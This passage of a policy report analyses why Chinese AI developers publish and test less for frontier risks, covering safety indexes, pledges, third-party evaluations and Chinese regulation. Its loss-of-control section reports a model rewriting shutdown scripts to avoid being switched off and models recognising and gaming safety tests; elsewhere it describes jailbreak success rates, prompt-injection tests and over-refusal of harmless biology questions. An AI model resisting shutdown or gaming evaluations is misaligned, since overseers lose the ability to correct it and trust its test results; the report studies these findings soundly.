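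Zhipu and DeepSeek differ in other ways that could affect their scores. Zhipu is a listed company that answered the survey, while DeepSeek's founder rarely speaks in public. The index cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. A company under such an instruction might publish little about safety even if it had plenty of money. That can't explain the whole gap, because roughly two-fifths of it comes from the current-harms domain, where the experts could look at how the models behaved.

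The index would be a better test if it also graded ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax. Adding them would more than double the number of Chinese companies and allow a comparison of three rich groups with four start-ups. For now, the index and the SemiAnalysis count both make it hard to argue that margins alone determine which Chinese companies disclose more, though margins may still have some effect.

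### The pledges of 2024

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the month the price war began. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework, which explains how they will assess and manage severe risks from their models. Seven of the nine companies in the index signed. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks, but Zhipu and the French developer Mistral had not.

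Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI safe. It hadn't published the plan because the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain. Other developers face the same uncertainty and deal with it by issuing new versions of their published plans. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, had reached version 3.1.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek signed the Chinese industry alliance's commitments in December 2024. These commitments have not led any of the three Chinese companies in the index to publish a framework. The experts raised some grades slightly because companies had signed relevant pledges, but one expert dismissed the pledges as "generic and used only as a reference".

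A lack of know-how does not explain the missing documents well. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, has published a detailed framework that it wrote with the safety organization Concordia, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* mentions. A Chinese company could adapt that framework, or one of the American ones, with a few people and some legal advice. Running the tests would take more skill than writing the document.

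Thin margins are an equally poor explanation, because a safety framework costs little to write. The greater burden is the if-then commitment in a serious framework, which could oblige the company to delay a release. A developer that replaces its best model every few months has good reason to avoid putting that in writing. The LessWrong post doesn't count the Shanghai laboratory as a frontier developer, so the laboratory presumably had less to lose by publishing a framework. It is only one example, and as a research institute it may also be more used to publishing.

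### xAI, Mistral and the weakened pause pledges

Some companies outside the Chinese price war also have weak safety practices. Elon Musk's xAI scored 0.65 and Mistral scored 0.33, the lowest score. The American companies' scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a range about five times as wide as the Chinese companies' range.

xAI has published a safety framework and reported results from biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests of Grok 4.1. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure connecting bad test results to release decisions. The company fell from fourth place to seventh and, for the first time, did not answer the survey.

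Mistral published no framework and no tests for dangerous capabilities. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics", so its leaders' beliefs may be enough to explain its score. Leaders' beliefs explain Zhipu's score less well, since Peng signed a call to ban superintelligence and Zhipu still received the same F for existential safety as Mistral.

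xAI and Mistral are imperfect comparisons because they compete with cheap Chinese models for some customers, so the price war may put some pressure on them too. Still, their low scores make it unlikely that poor safety work requires conditions found only in China.

The leading American developers offer better evidence on haste. Several had promised to stop development on their own if a model became too dangerous. By June 2026, four of them had weakened or abandoned such promises:

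- Anthropic replaced binding commitments in February 2026 with recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It now says it would consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do.
- OpenAI left itself room to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behavior.
- Google DeepMind effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
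- Meta also retreated from its pause commitments.

One expert on the panel complained that all the developers now allow themselves an exception when competitors are less strict. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

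This is close to what the race models predict, and it happened at companies with healthier finances than most Chinese developers. Anthropic had less reason than Zhipu to worry about the cost of testers, but its higher margin gave it more to lose from a pause. Competition may not have been the only cause, since a company may cite its competitors to justify a decision it made for other reasons.

However, the same four companies kept publishing safety frameworks and test results while they weakened their promises to stop. Haste may explain why a company won't commit to a delay, but it doesn't explain well why Chinese developers publish so little about the tests they do run. A company can publish its test results the same day it releases a model, without delaying the release.

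California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the role of any outside testers, by the time they release a new model. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before any of the three states acted, so the laws can't be the original reason for the practice. The laws also don't guarantee good work, since the institute's experts still found that the companies rarely set numerical thresholds and that almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

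## Tests of models and evidence of technical know-how

When a US government center tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in mid-2026, the model refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but it never refused to turn a software flaw into a working attack when the user stated no bad purpose. Other testers have found similar gaps in other Chinese models. These companies clearly know how to train a model to refuse, but it is less clear whether they have specialists who can recognize a dangerous task that looks like ordinary work.

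### The testers and their interests

DeepSeek paid for one of the most detailed tests of its own model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version of V4-Pro with the April version, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia designed and interpreted them, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no say over the findings. But Concordia also sells advice on AI safety, which gives it some reason to avoid offending potential customers. The assessment came out in late November, fifteen weeks after the date in the model's name, apparently too late to influence the release.

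CAICT, the state institute that tracks token prices, also tests models. It works with an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part, and gives certificates to those that do. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, notes that CAICT leaves company names out of most of its results. Companies would presumably be less willing to take part if the results embarrassed them.

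The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the opposite bias, if any. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which enforces the restrictions on chip exports. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI described their censorship and weak security as possible risks to US national security. But it also publishes findings favorable to Chinese developers. CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks.

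The same evaluation shows why it matters who picks the tests. On benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models. CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, including some unpublished ones, and found a gap of about eight months. A developer that evaluates its own safety could likewise pick tests that overstate it.

CAISI's comparisons have a different weakness. CAISI downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on its own servers, but it tests American models through cloud services, with any extra filters the developer has added. A Chinese developer's API may also have filters, and CAISI warns that its results might have been different if it had used that API. The difference could be large, because in the DeepSeek tests, Concordia AI found that extra guardrails raised the model's resistance to attack by between 18.2 and 47.3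 points out of 100. Testing an open-weight model without filters is still fair, because an attacker can also run it without them.

### Cyberattacks

In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model as controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk. The tests included writing code from a description, rewriting existing code and explaining code, and they covered ordinary errors as well as misuse.

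Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of their attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. When testers used advanced tricks to get past the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. They resisted 53.7 percent of the malicious rewriting tasks.

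Although the ratings are anonymous, at least five of the eleven models rated medium or high risk were Alibaba's, because Zhipu and DeepSeek had only six models between them. Lack of money can't explain these ratings at a company of Alibaba's size, but Alibaba may have put little work into some of the models because they were small or old.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports two tests of whether the model refuses cyber requests. The first consisted of 30 single requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The second consisted of ten longer tasks in which the model had up to 300 turns to develop an attack on a known software flaw, and it never refused.

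It is hard to tell whether this was an oversight. Security engineers build such attacks to test their own systems, so a model that refused would be less useful to some of Zhipu's coding customers. A filter that lets engineers through and stops criminals needs a way to tell them apart, such as identity checks. Those checks cost money, drive some people away, and don't work on a downloaded copy of the model.

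The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop or carry out cyberattacks. One exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts and got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models.

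The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had built a path through it, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-run company. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable American models did so in about 20 cases. But missing safeguards do more harm when a model can sometimes complete an attack. Moonshot has since removed cyberattack material from the training data of a newer Kimi model.

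DeepSeek's August model appears less dangerous in this respect. Concordia AI found that it could help someone find and exploit flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

### Biology and chemistry

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. It differed from the American models even without a jailbreak. CAISI measured whether the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, not whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer counted against the safeguards as much as a correct one.

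More refusals don't always mean better safeguards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests both whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and whether they answer harmless ones. Biologists with PhD-level expertise wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into topics that models should restrict, topics that should be open to verified researchers, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. In autumn 2026, one Anthropic model answered about 37 percent of the harmless prompts, and a few weeks later it answered about 57 percent. Some of the American lead in refusing biology questions may therefore come from refusing legitimate ones.

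American safeguards also fail sometimes. The security company Gray Swan tests models against jailbreaks from people seeking help with biological or chemical weapons. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an attempt has a 2.9 percent chance of breaking the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 6.2 percent chance of breaking those of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 24 times would have an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at least once.

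DeepSeek's August model scored above human baselines on some biology benchmarks, and Concordia AI thinks it might help people solve certain laboratory problems they otherwise couldn't for lack of knowledge. It showed extensive knowledge of chemistry but was not the strongest model in the comparison. Jailbreaks adapted to the model cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points across the areas of risk. Guardrails helped most in biology, where they produced a 47.3-point improvement. Whoever built them either knew enough biology to recognize dangerous requests or could get a filter from someone who did.

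### Loss of control

The results of tests for loss of control are more worrying but less reliable. DeepSeek's August model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. The model showed limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods, so it probably couldn't have done much if it had avoided shutdown. A month earlier, AsiaOne had reported similar results from a Chinese safety group, along with a tendency to exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

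The shutdown test was also among those that DeepSeek's model often recognized as tests. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

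A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat the situation as a game and do something it would otherwise avoid. The 40 percent figure could therefore be too low or too high. A developer needs considerable skill to run these tests well, because someone has to read the model's reasoning for signs that the result isn't genuine.

### Changes since 2025

Concordia also monitors models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for risks in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. A model's score on Concordia's Risk Index goes up with dangerous abilities and down with better safeguards. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, a LessWrong summary of the first results, says the highest score had risen by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry.

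OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low scores throughout that first year. The scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in the three areas that concern misuse. The biology score of Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply, even though Tencent is a wealthy company. The falling scores suggest that Chinese developers can learn to reduce misuse risks, although a model can also score lower because it is worse at the dangerous tasks.

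Concordia's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to AI Safety in China. A lack of know-how fits this split better than a shortage of money alone, which should have held back both. American companies lack this know-how too. Developers have years of experience in training models to refuse harmful questions, but nobody has an equally well-tried way to make an agent accept being shut down.

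Concordia launched version 2.0 of the monitor in July 2026 and reported that risk scores had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. Scores can rise that much without any safeguard getting worse. If a model becomes able to do three times as many dangerous tasks and still refuses nine in ten, it will help with three times as many as before. Changes to the tests in the new version may also account for some of the rise.

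### Content controls and frontier safeguards in the same models

When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it found both censorship and security shortcomings. The company had evidently made its models follow at least some Chinese political restrictions, as the law requires, but it did much worse on security.

CAICT found a similar contrast in agents that run on phones and other devices. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT's results for the first quarter of 2026 showed that the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many failed to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks reliably. A filter can look for forbidden words, but to recognize a malicious task it may have to follow a series of actions that are each harmless on their own.

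These contrasts arise partly because some tests are harder than others. China's content standard requires a model to refuse 95 percent of forbidden questions when they are asked directly, while tests of frontier safeguards often include jailbreaks or long tasks. GLM-5.2 did well on direct, openly malicious cyber requests, which are closer to what the content standard measures.

Content controls also fail on harder tests. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it. ChinAI notes that in another test, CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, found sensitive material in 6 percent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. A company that checked only the final answers could have missed this material.

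Biology is the clearest exception. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than American models did even when testers asked directly, so the difficulty of the test doesn't explain the gap. Zhipu could have used the method that works for content controls, which is to write hundreds of questions, train the model to refuse them and measure the result. It would have needed biologists to choose the questions.

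GLM-5.2's best safeguard result was in resisting hidden instructions from attackers, which protects its own users. An agent that reads someone's email can come across such instructions, for example an order to send private files elsewhere. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind through emails, calendar events and documents, and none worked. Against attacks that CAISI developed specifically for it, the model was weaker than the American models but stronger than other open-weight models.

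Defending an agent against hidden instructions is at least as hard as training a model to refuse a question, so Zhipu doesn't lack general engineering skill. It has a stronger commercial reason to defend agents than to train refusals, because a business won't buy an agent that leaks its files. This fits the explanation that companies neglect the safeguards their customers don't pay for, but it doesn't show that Zhipu could have built good biological safeguards if customers had wanted them.

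### The case for a know-how gap

The strongest argument that know-how is missing is that little of the practical work is public. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry group of leading Western developers, describes the protections its members use or are researching, along with their known limits. It calls this work nascent. An engineer can learn from such a document that developers use classifiers to screen requests, but building a good classifier also requires thousands of examples of dangerous and harmless requests, a record of the attacks that got through, and a sense of how many false alarms customers will tolerate. Developers have good reason to keep much of this secret, because it would also help attackers.

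Outside specialists can find problems that a developer's own staff miss. The biosecurity organization SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused one class of dangerous requests that earlier OpenAI models had refused. SecureBio delivered its first findings after four days, and OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request in the test.

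The versions with all safeguards on had refused these requests from the beginning, so the mistake might never have harmed anyone. But it affected a leading developer with a large safety staff, and biologists who had already written the right test were the ones who found it. A Chinese company that ran only general safety tests could easily release a model with the same problem and believe that its safeguards worked.

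Governments hold some of the most relevant expertise. People who have worked on defenses against biological weapons know which information would help an attacker, but often can't discuss it. American developers can get help from their own government's testers. CAISI tested several American models with their extra safeguards disabled, which the developers must have arranged. British officials have tested leading models too.

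Chinese developers have fewer places to get such help. CAICT's 58-page safety report of November 2025 did not discuss biological, chemical or nuclear risks. AI Safety in China called the omission surprising because CAICT's president had described those risks as important. CAICT added dangerous misuse, deception and loss of control to its benchmark in February 2026. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and it hadn't said when it would publish results for the rest. China's military and public health institutes surely employ people with the right knowledge, but companies may not be able to consult them.

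Experienced staff are also scarce. Zhipu's small safety center works mostly on immediate product safety. Most Chinese groups that research frontier safety are at universities, where people learn to test a new method on a small or older model and publish it. They don't normally learn to run a filter on millions of requests a day, or to tell a product manager that a release isn't ready. A company that hired them would still need time to build that experience.

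### The case against it

Chinese developers can draw on other companies' safety work. At least twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Chinese models were about eight months behind American ones in general ability, so their developers could read how American companies had handled similarly capable models before releasing their own. They had less time in cybersecurity, where CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with an Anthropic model only four months older.

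Chinese experts follow foreign work closely. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* discusses a report whose four authors came from CAICT, the industry alliance and two government ministries. They cite German research on jailbreaks and an international list of the ten most serious vulnerabilities in language-model software. Tencent's research institute had used the same list.

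Researchers in China also produce such work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, offers specific ways to reduce the risks of misuse and loss of control. In an earlier round of tests, the laboratory covered seven areas, including biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and set warning levels it called yellow and red lines. The laboratory also worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build PACEbench, which tests whether models can attack realistic networks with real defenses. None of the seven models in its first trial got past the defenses.

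Companies have taken part in some of this research. Ant Group worked with Tsinghua University on security for OpenClaw, a popular agent program that prompted warnings from several Chinese agencies in early 2026. DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. ByteDance has set up a new safety department. Most of the companies' work is on agents and software, where better safety also makes a product easier to sell.

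A company can also buy skills it doesn't have, as DeepSeek did when it hired Concordia. Concordia had published its first monitoring results about a year before its DeepSeek assessment came out, so DeepSeek and its competitors could have ordered similar tests much earlier. This is stronger evidence that companies could have tested their models than that they could have fixed them, because a company still has to fix the problems a consultant finds.

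Haste or lack of interest explains one failure in particular better than ignorance does. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test*, by the safety research group FAR.AI, reported that a publicly known weakness in DeepSeek's previous model was still present in V4 Pro. DeepSeek might not have known how to fix it, but checking for it would have required no biologists and almost no money, and a developer that found it could at least have delayed the release.

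DeepSeek's later progress also suggests that it already had basic safety skills in April. Concordia found that safety had improved substantially between the April and August versions of V4-Pro, less than four months apart. With guardrails on, the August version was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. If the company had lacked those skills in April, it would probably have needed longer than that to hire and train people. The money it raised in June may have helped, though it could have afforded the safety work before then.

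A lack of know-how is a much better explanation for weak biological safeguards than for weak cyber safeguards. AI developers employ many software engineers, China has a big cybersecurity industry, and by mid-2025 CAICT was measuring how well coding models resisted misuse. Few people at a language-model company can judge advice about a pathogen, and staff can't safely learn to do so by trial and error.

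### Research papers and funding

Chinese research on frontier safety is growing. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia's counts of around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, an increase of nearly 60 percent. Monthly counts can fluctuate because researchers rush to meet conference deadlines, and the number of AI papers on all subjects has also been growing. The counts don't show how good the papers are or whether any company used them.

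Concordia identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The others presumably include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-authored about one paper in ten. This suggests that China has plenty of people who can do safety research, but that most of them don't work where companies build and release models.

Nobody seems to have published a total for what China spends on AI safety research. Donations are the only part with any figures, and those don't separate out AI safety. Chinese social organizations and Red Cross bodies received donations of money and goods worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, about three-quarters of it from companies. Scientific research of every kind got 14.6 billion yuan. The figures also leave out university budgets, government grants and companies' own research spending, which probably pay for most of the papers.

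Independent safety researchers in China appear to get very little funding. Nick Corvino, who covered their careers for ChinaTalk in October 2026, wrote that they have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Foreign donors can't easily fund them, because a foreign nonprofit has to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to go through the partner's bank account. In the United States and Britain, private donors have supported independent safety groups for years, and some of the people who started there now work for AI companies.

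Chinese safety groups can also sell their services, but then they depend on developers who are willing to pay. If few developers pay, few people can gain experience in the work, and a company that later decides to take safety seriously will have trouble finding anyone to hire. Commercial pressure may therefore cause part of the shortage of know-how.

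## What Chinese law and customers require

Chinese developers pay people to write test questions on forbidden topics, update keyword lists and retrain models that give unacceptable answers, because they can't legally launch a public chatbot without this work. No published Chinese rule requires them to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and customers rarely seem to ask for such tests.

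### Registration before launch

The basic rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven Chinese central government agencies issued together. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those sold through an API. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator. In practice, these requirements apply to general-purpose chatbots.

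Providers do most of the testing themselves. They submit their keyword libraries and test questions when they register, according to AI Safety in China, and inspectors can also ask them to explain their training data and algorithms. Three national standards, in effect since November 2025, describe the tests. The standards are officially "recommended", but companies treat them as compulsory because registration depends on them.

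The assessment includes several checks besides the refusal test described earlier, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions. People check 4,000 items of training data by hand. Software scans a tenth of the data, and more than 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable. The model also answers 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A separate standard requires developers to train the model on at least 200 examples for each of the 31 listed risks, or 6,200 in all.

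Running the 1,000 general questions and the 600 in the refusal test would cost about $13, even if every answer took 2,000 tokens at DeepSeek's peak price for V4-Pro. Most of the expense therefore comes from staff time and waiting for approval.

The 2023 measures set no fines of their own. Penalties in other laws apply where they exist. Otherwise regulators can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases suspend the service. At Zhipu's August 2026 sales and first-half margin, a month's suspension of its model platform would cost about 220 million yuan in gross profit, more than five times the yearly cost of the twenty-person safety team in the earlier example. That is an upper limit, because the measures don't cover sales abroad, but it is enough to make even a company with thin margins pay for compliance.

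### Labels, companions and agents

Since September 2025, providers have had to mark AI-generated content with a hidden label in the file's data, and with a visible notice where people might mistake the content for something real. Social media platforms must look for the hidden labels, and app stores must check that new apps can add them. These rules help people recognize fake videos but don't require anyone to test what a model can do.

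The rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026, require more. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the final version, which CAC and four other agencies issued in April. Services that offer continuous emotional interaction must provide separate modes for different age groups and get a parent's consent for users under 14. They can't offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must also step in when a user seems suicidal, so providers must be able to recognize children and people in crisis.

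The detailed standards for agents that carry out tasks are still proposals. In spring 2026, TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published a 90-page report that describes 11 threats, such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools. The report proposes eight new standards and gives six of them priority over the next one or two years. Agent developers have no agent-specific test to pass until TC260 finishes the standards and regulators start asking for the results.

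### Rules that outweighed commercial haste

Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, when Chinese companies were rushing to release rivals to ChatGPT. Only invited users could try it until 31 August, when Baidu opened it to the general public after regulators had approved it.

Part of that wait was for the rules themselves, which took effect on 15 August, so it overstates how long an ordinary registration takes. Baidu's competitors also had to wait. Zhipu opened its chatbot on the same day as Baidu, and OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China. A delay that applies to everyone harms a company far less than one it chooses alone, because its customers can't switch to a competitor. Developers have since replaced their models every few months, so registration evidently no longer delays each new version that long.

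More recently, the companion rules led Alibaba and ByteDance to withdraw features that let people create assistants with their own personalities and speaking styles, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*, a July 2026 newsletter item. The companies called these assistants "agents", though many were tutors or role-playing characters rather than programs that carry out long tasks. Alibaba's Qwen removed humanlike agents on 10 July and its other agent services on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao closed its feature on 15 July and gave users until 15 October to view their old chats.

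Alibaba took its features offline until it could work out how to comply, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). The final rules had been public for about three months by then. The rules exempt educational tools and workplace assistants that don't involve emotional bonding, so the companies seem to have withdrawn more than they had to, apparently because they preferred losing a popular feature to guessing where the limits were.

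It is uncertain how much money the companies gave up. Free role-playing characters use computing power and may bring in little revenue, so a company would find it much harder to withdraw its best coding model. Still, two of the largest companies in the price war removed products on a regulator's schedule while competing for the same users.

### The framework of September 2026

Unlike the binding rules, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses frontier risks at length. It describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI may begin to improve itself faster than people can predict or control.

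The framework is not binding because it is guidance from a standards committee, which can't fine a company or suspend its service. TC260 prepared it under CAC's direction to build agreement about risks and how to respond to them, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, argued in an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework can still influence companies. He said regulators can use it as a yardstick, and companies that follow it will earn more trust from users.

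Safety standards have little effect without testing, and Wang Zhiwei, an official at CAC's data and technology center, told state media that China still lacked routine professional testing of safety guardrails. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) also quotes a researcher on the intended system, in which companies would assess themselves, outside organizations would verify the results, and regulators would make spot checks.

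CAC could make such tests compulsory without a new law. The content tests began in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that TC260 published in February 2024, 21 months before the national standard took effect. According to the translation in the legal archive AGORA, that document already required providers to run the tests and submit a report when they registered. Officials could add a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks or pathogens to registration in the same way, if they had people who could judge the results.

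### Compliance without dangerous-capability tests

SemiAnalysis claims that a developer can meet every Chinese rule without evaluating its model for dangerous capabilities. The table lists the provisions that come closest to contradicting this claim.

| Rule | Closest provision | How a developer can comply without the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 measures | Providers must restrict and report users they find breaking the law | The duty starts only once they discover the activity |
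| National content standard | Models must refuse content that endangers national security | Refusing test questions doesn't involve measuring what the model can do |
| Emergency guidelines of 2025 | Companies should prepare for incidents, including a model that shares hacking techniques | A response plan doesn't require a capability test |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law of 2025 | Better risk monitoring and safety oversight | The new article gives these tasks to the state |
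| Ethics review measures of 2026 | A committee must review AI projects before they start | The committee can approve a project without one |
| Framework 3.0 | Warnings about deception, cyberattacks and loss of control | Following it is voluntary |

The claim therefore holds for the published rules. It is weakest for the ethics review, because some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts, who could ask for test results. CAICT and another state institute plan to write more detailed standards for these reviews, and those standards could require capability tests. Officials may also ask for tests informally.

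The legal gap is widest for companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public. The 2023 measures exempt these companies, even if they use a very capable model internally. In a *Science* article that AI Safety in China summarizes, Chinese legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek explain that the rules focus on services and exempt research and the release of open-weight models. They also recommend more caution with frontier models and ask developers for better evidence that their safeguards work.

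Standards writers were aware of these risks well before 2026. An early preparatory document for the content standard mentioned deception, self-replication, malware, and biological or chemical weapons, according to AI Safety in China, but the draft national standard and the final version left them out. If TC260 had added all five as separate risks, developers would have needed 200 training examples for each, or 1,000 more in total, an increase of 16 percent. The leading developers could easily have covered the cost, though they would have needed a biologist to write good examples about pathogens.

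### What customers pay for

Chinese law gives business customers a reason to care about content controls. A company saves time by building its public app on a registered model, because the model's developer has already passed the tests and the app can go through a simpler local registration. If the model produces banned political content, the company that runs the app may also be held responsible. A developer can therefore recover some of its spending on content controls through sales.

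Businesses also pay to protect their own data. Some pay to have models installed on their own computers, and others want agents that resist hidden instructions in emails or documents. Protecting their own data gives them no reason to pay for safeguards against attacks on somebody else.

State purchasers have different priorities from private companies. They tend to want a registered model that runs on their own machines, increasingly with Chinese chips, but it isn't clear that they pay for frontier safeguards either. No public Chinese tender or business contract seems to pay a developer to test whether its models could help with biological weapons or pose a risk of loss of control. The best-known purchase of such tests was made by a developer, DeepSeek, under a contract with Concordia.

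A government department could change this by writing parts of Framework 3.0 into its contracts. Those parts would then bind the supplier, and a developer that had already done the tests would have an advantage over its competitors. Buyers may need help to write such terms. Tang Ning, of China's cybersecurity industry alliance, told 央广网 that industry groups could collect examples of good practice for customers and tell them about incidents.

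Some developers depend heavily on foreign customers. MiniMax, for example, earns most of its revenue outside mainland China, where the 2023 measures don't apply. But foreign worries about Chinese models have mostly been about privacy, censorship and data security. Italy's privacy regulator blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over its handling of personal data, and Australia banned the company's products from government devices a few days later. A developer could satisfy both governments without checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

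European law comes closer to giving developers a financial reason to fund frontier safeguards. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to assess and reduce severe risks, wherever the provider is based. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Zhipu's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be €15 million, about three times the yearly cost of the twenty-person safety team. But European officials might not pursue a developer in Beijing, and Zhipu could also stop selling in Europe.

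### Open weights and resale

A developer that gives its model away can lose even the customers who would pay for safety. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft began offering the model on its cloud. Microsoft said it had tested the model's safety first, and its cloud adds a content filter by default. A business that wanted DeepSeek's model with those protections could pay Microsoft, and DeepSeek would earn nothing from the sale.

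In the earlier example, a safety programme costs 10 million yuan and makes customers willing to pay 20 million more. A developer that serves all of them gains 10 million. If other hosts serve 70 percent of the model's customers, the developer collects 6 million and loses 4 million on the programme. It needs to serve at least half of the customers to break even.

Competition between hosts can also make filters harder to sustain. Other hosts that download a model also get the refusals its developer trained into it, so they benefit from that work without paying for it. But they can leave out the separate filter that the developer runs on its own API, charge a little less and attract customers who find refusals annoying.

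TC260's framework points out that people can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model, so a developer could reasonably conclude that some safety work on such a model is wasted. But the developer could still test the model before release and withhold it if it proved too dangerous, though the developer would then lose the publicity of a free release.

Chinese law doesn't make up for the lost reward. Another company that offers the model to the public in China is the service provider and has to register. If someone abroad runs a copy, neither the developer's filter nor the Chinese registration system applies.

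### Development as a state priority

Law and commercial pressure are arguably not separate explanations, because the Chinese government helps to create the commercial pressure. It wants AI companies to grow quickly, so it may leave out rules that would slow them down. TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" in the same framework where it warns about loss of control.

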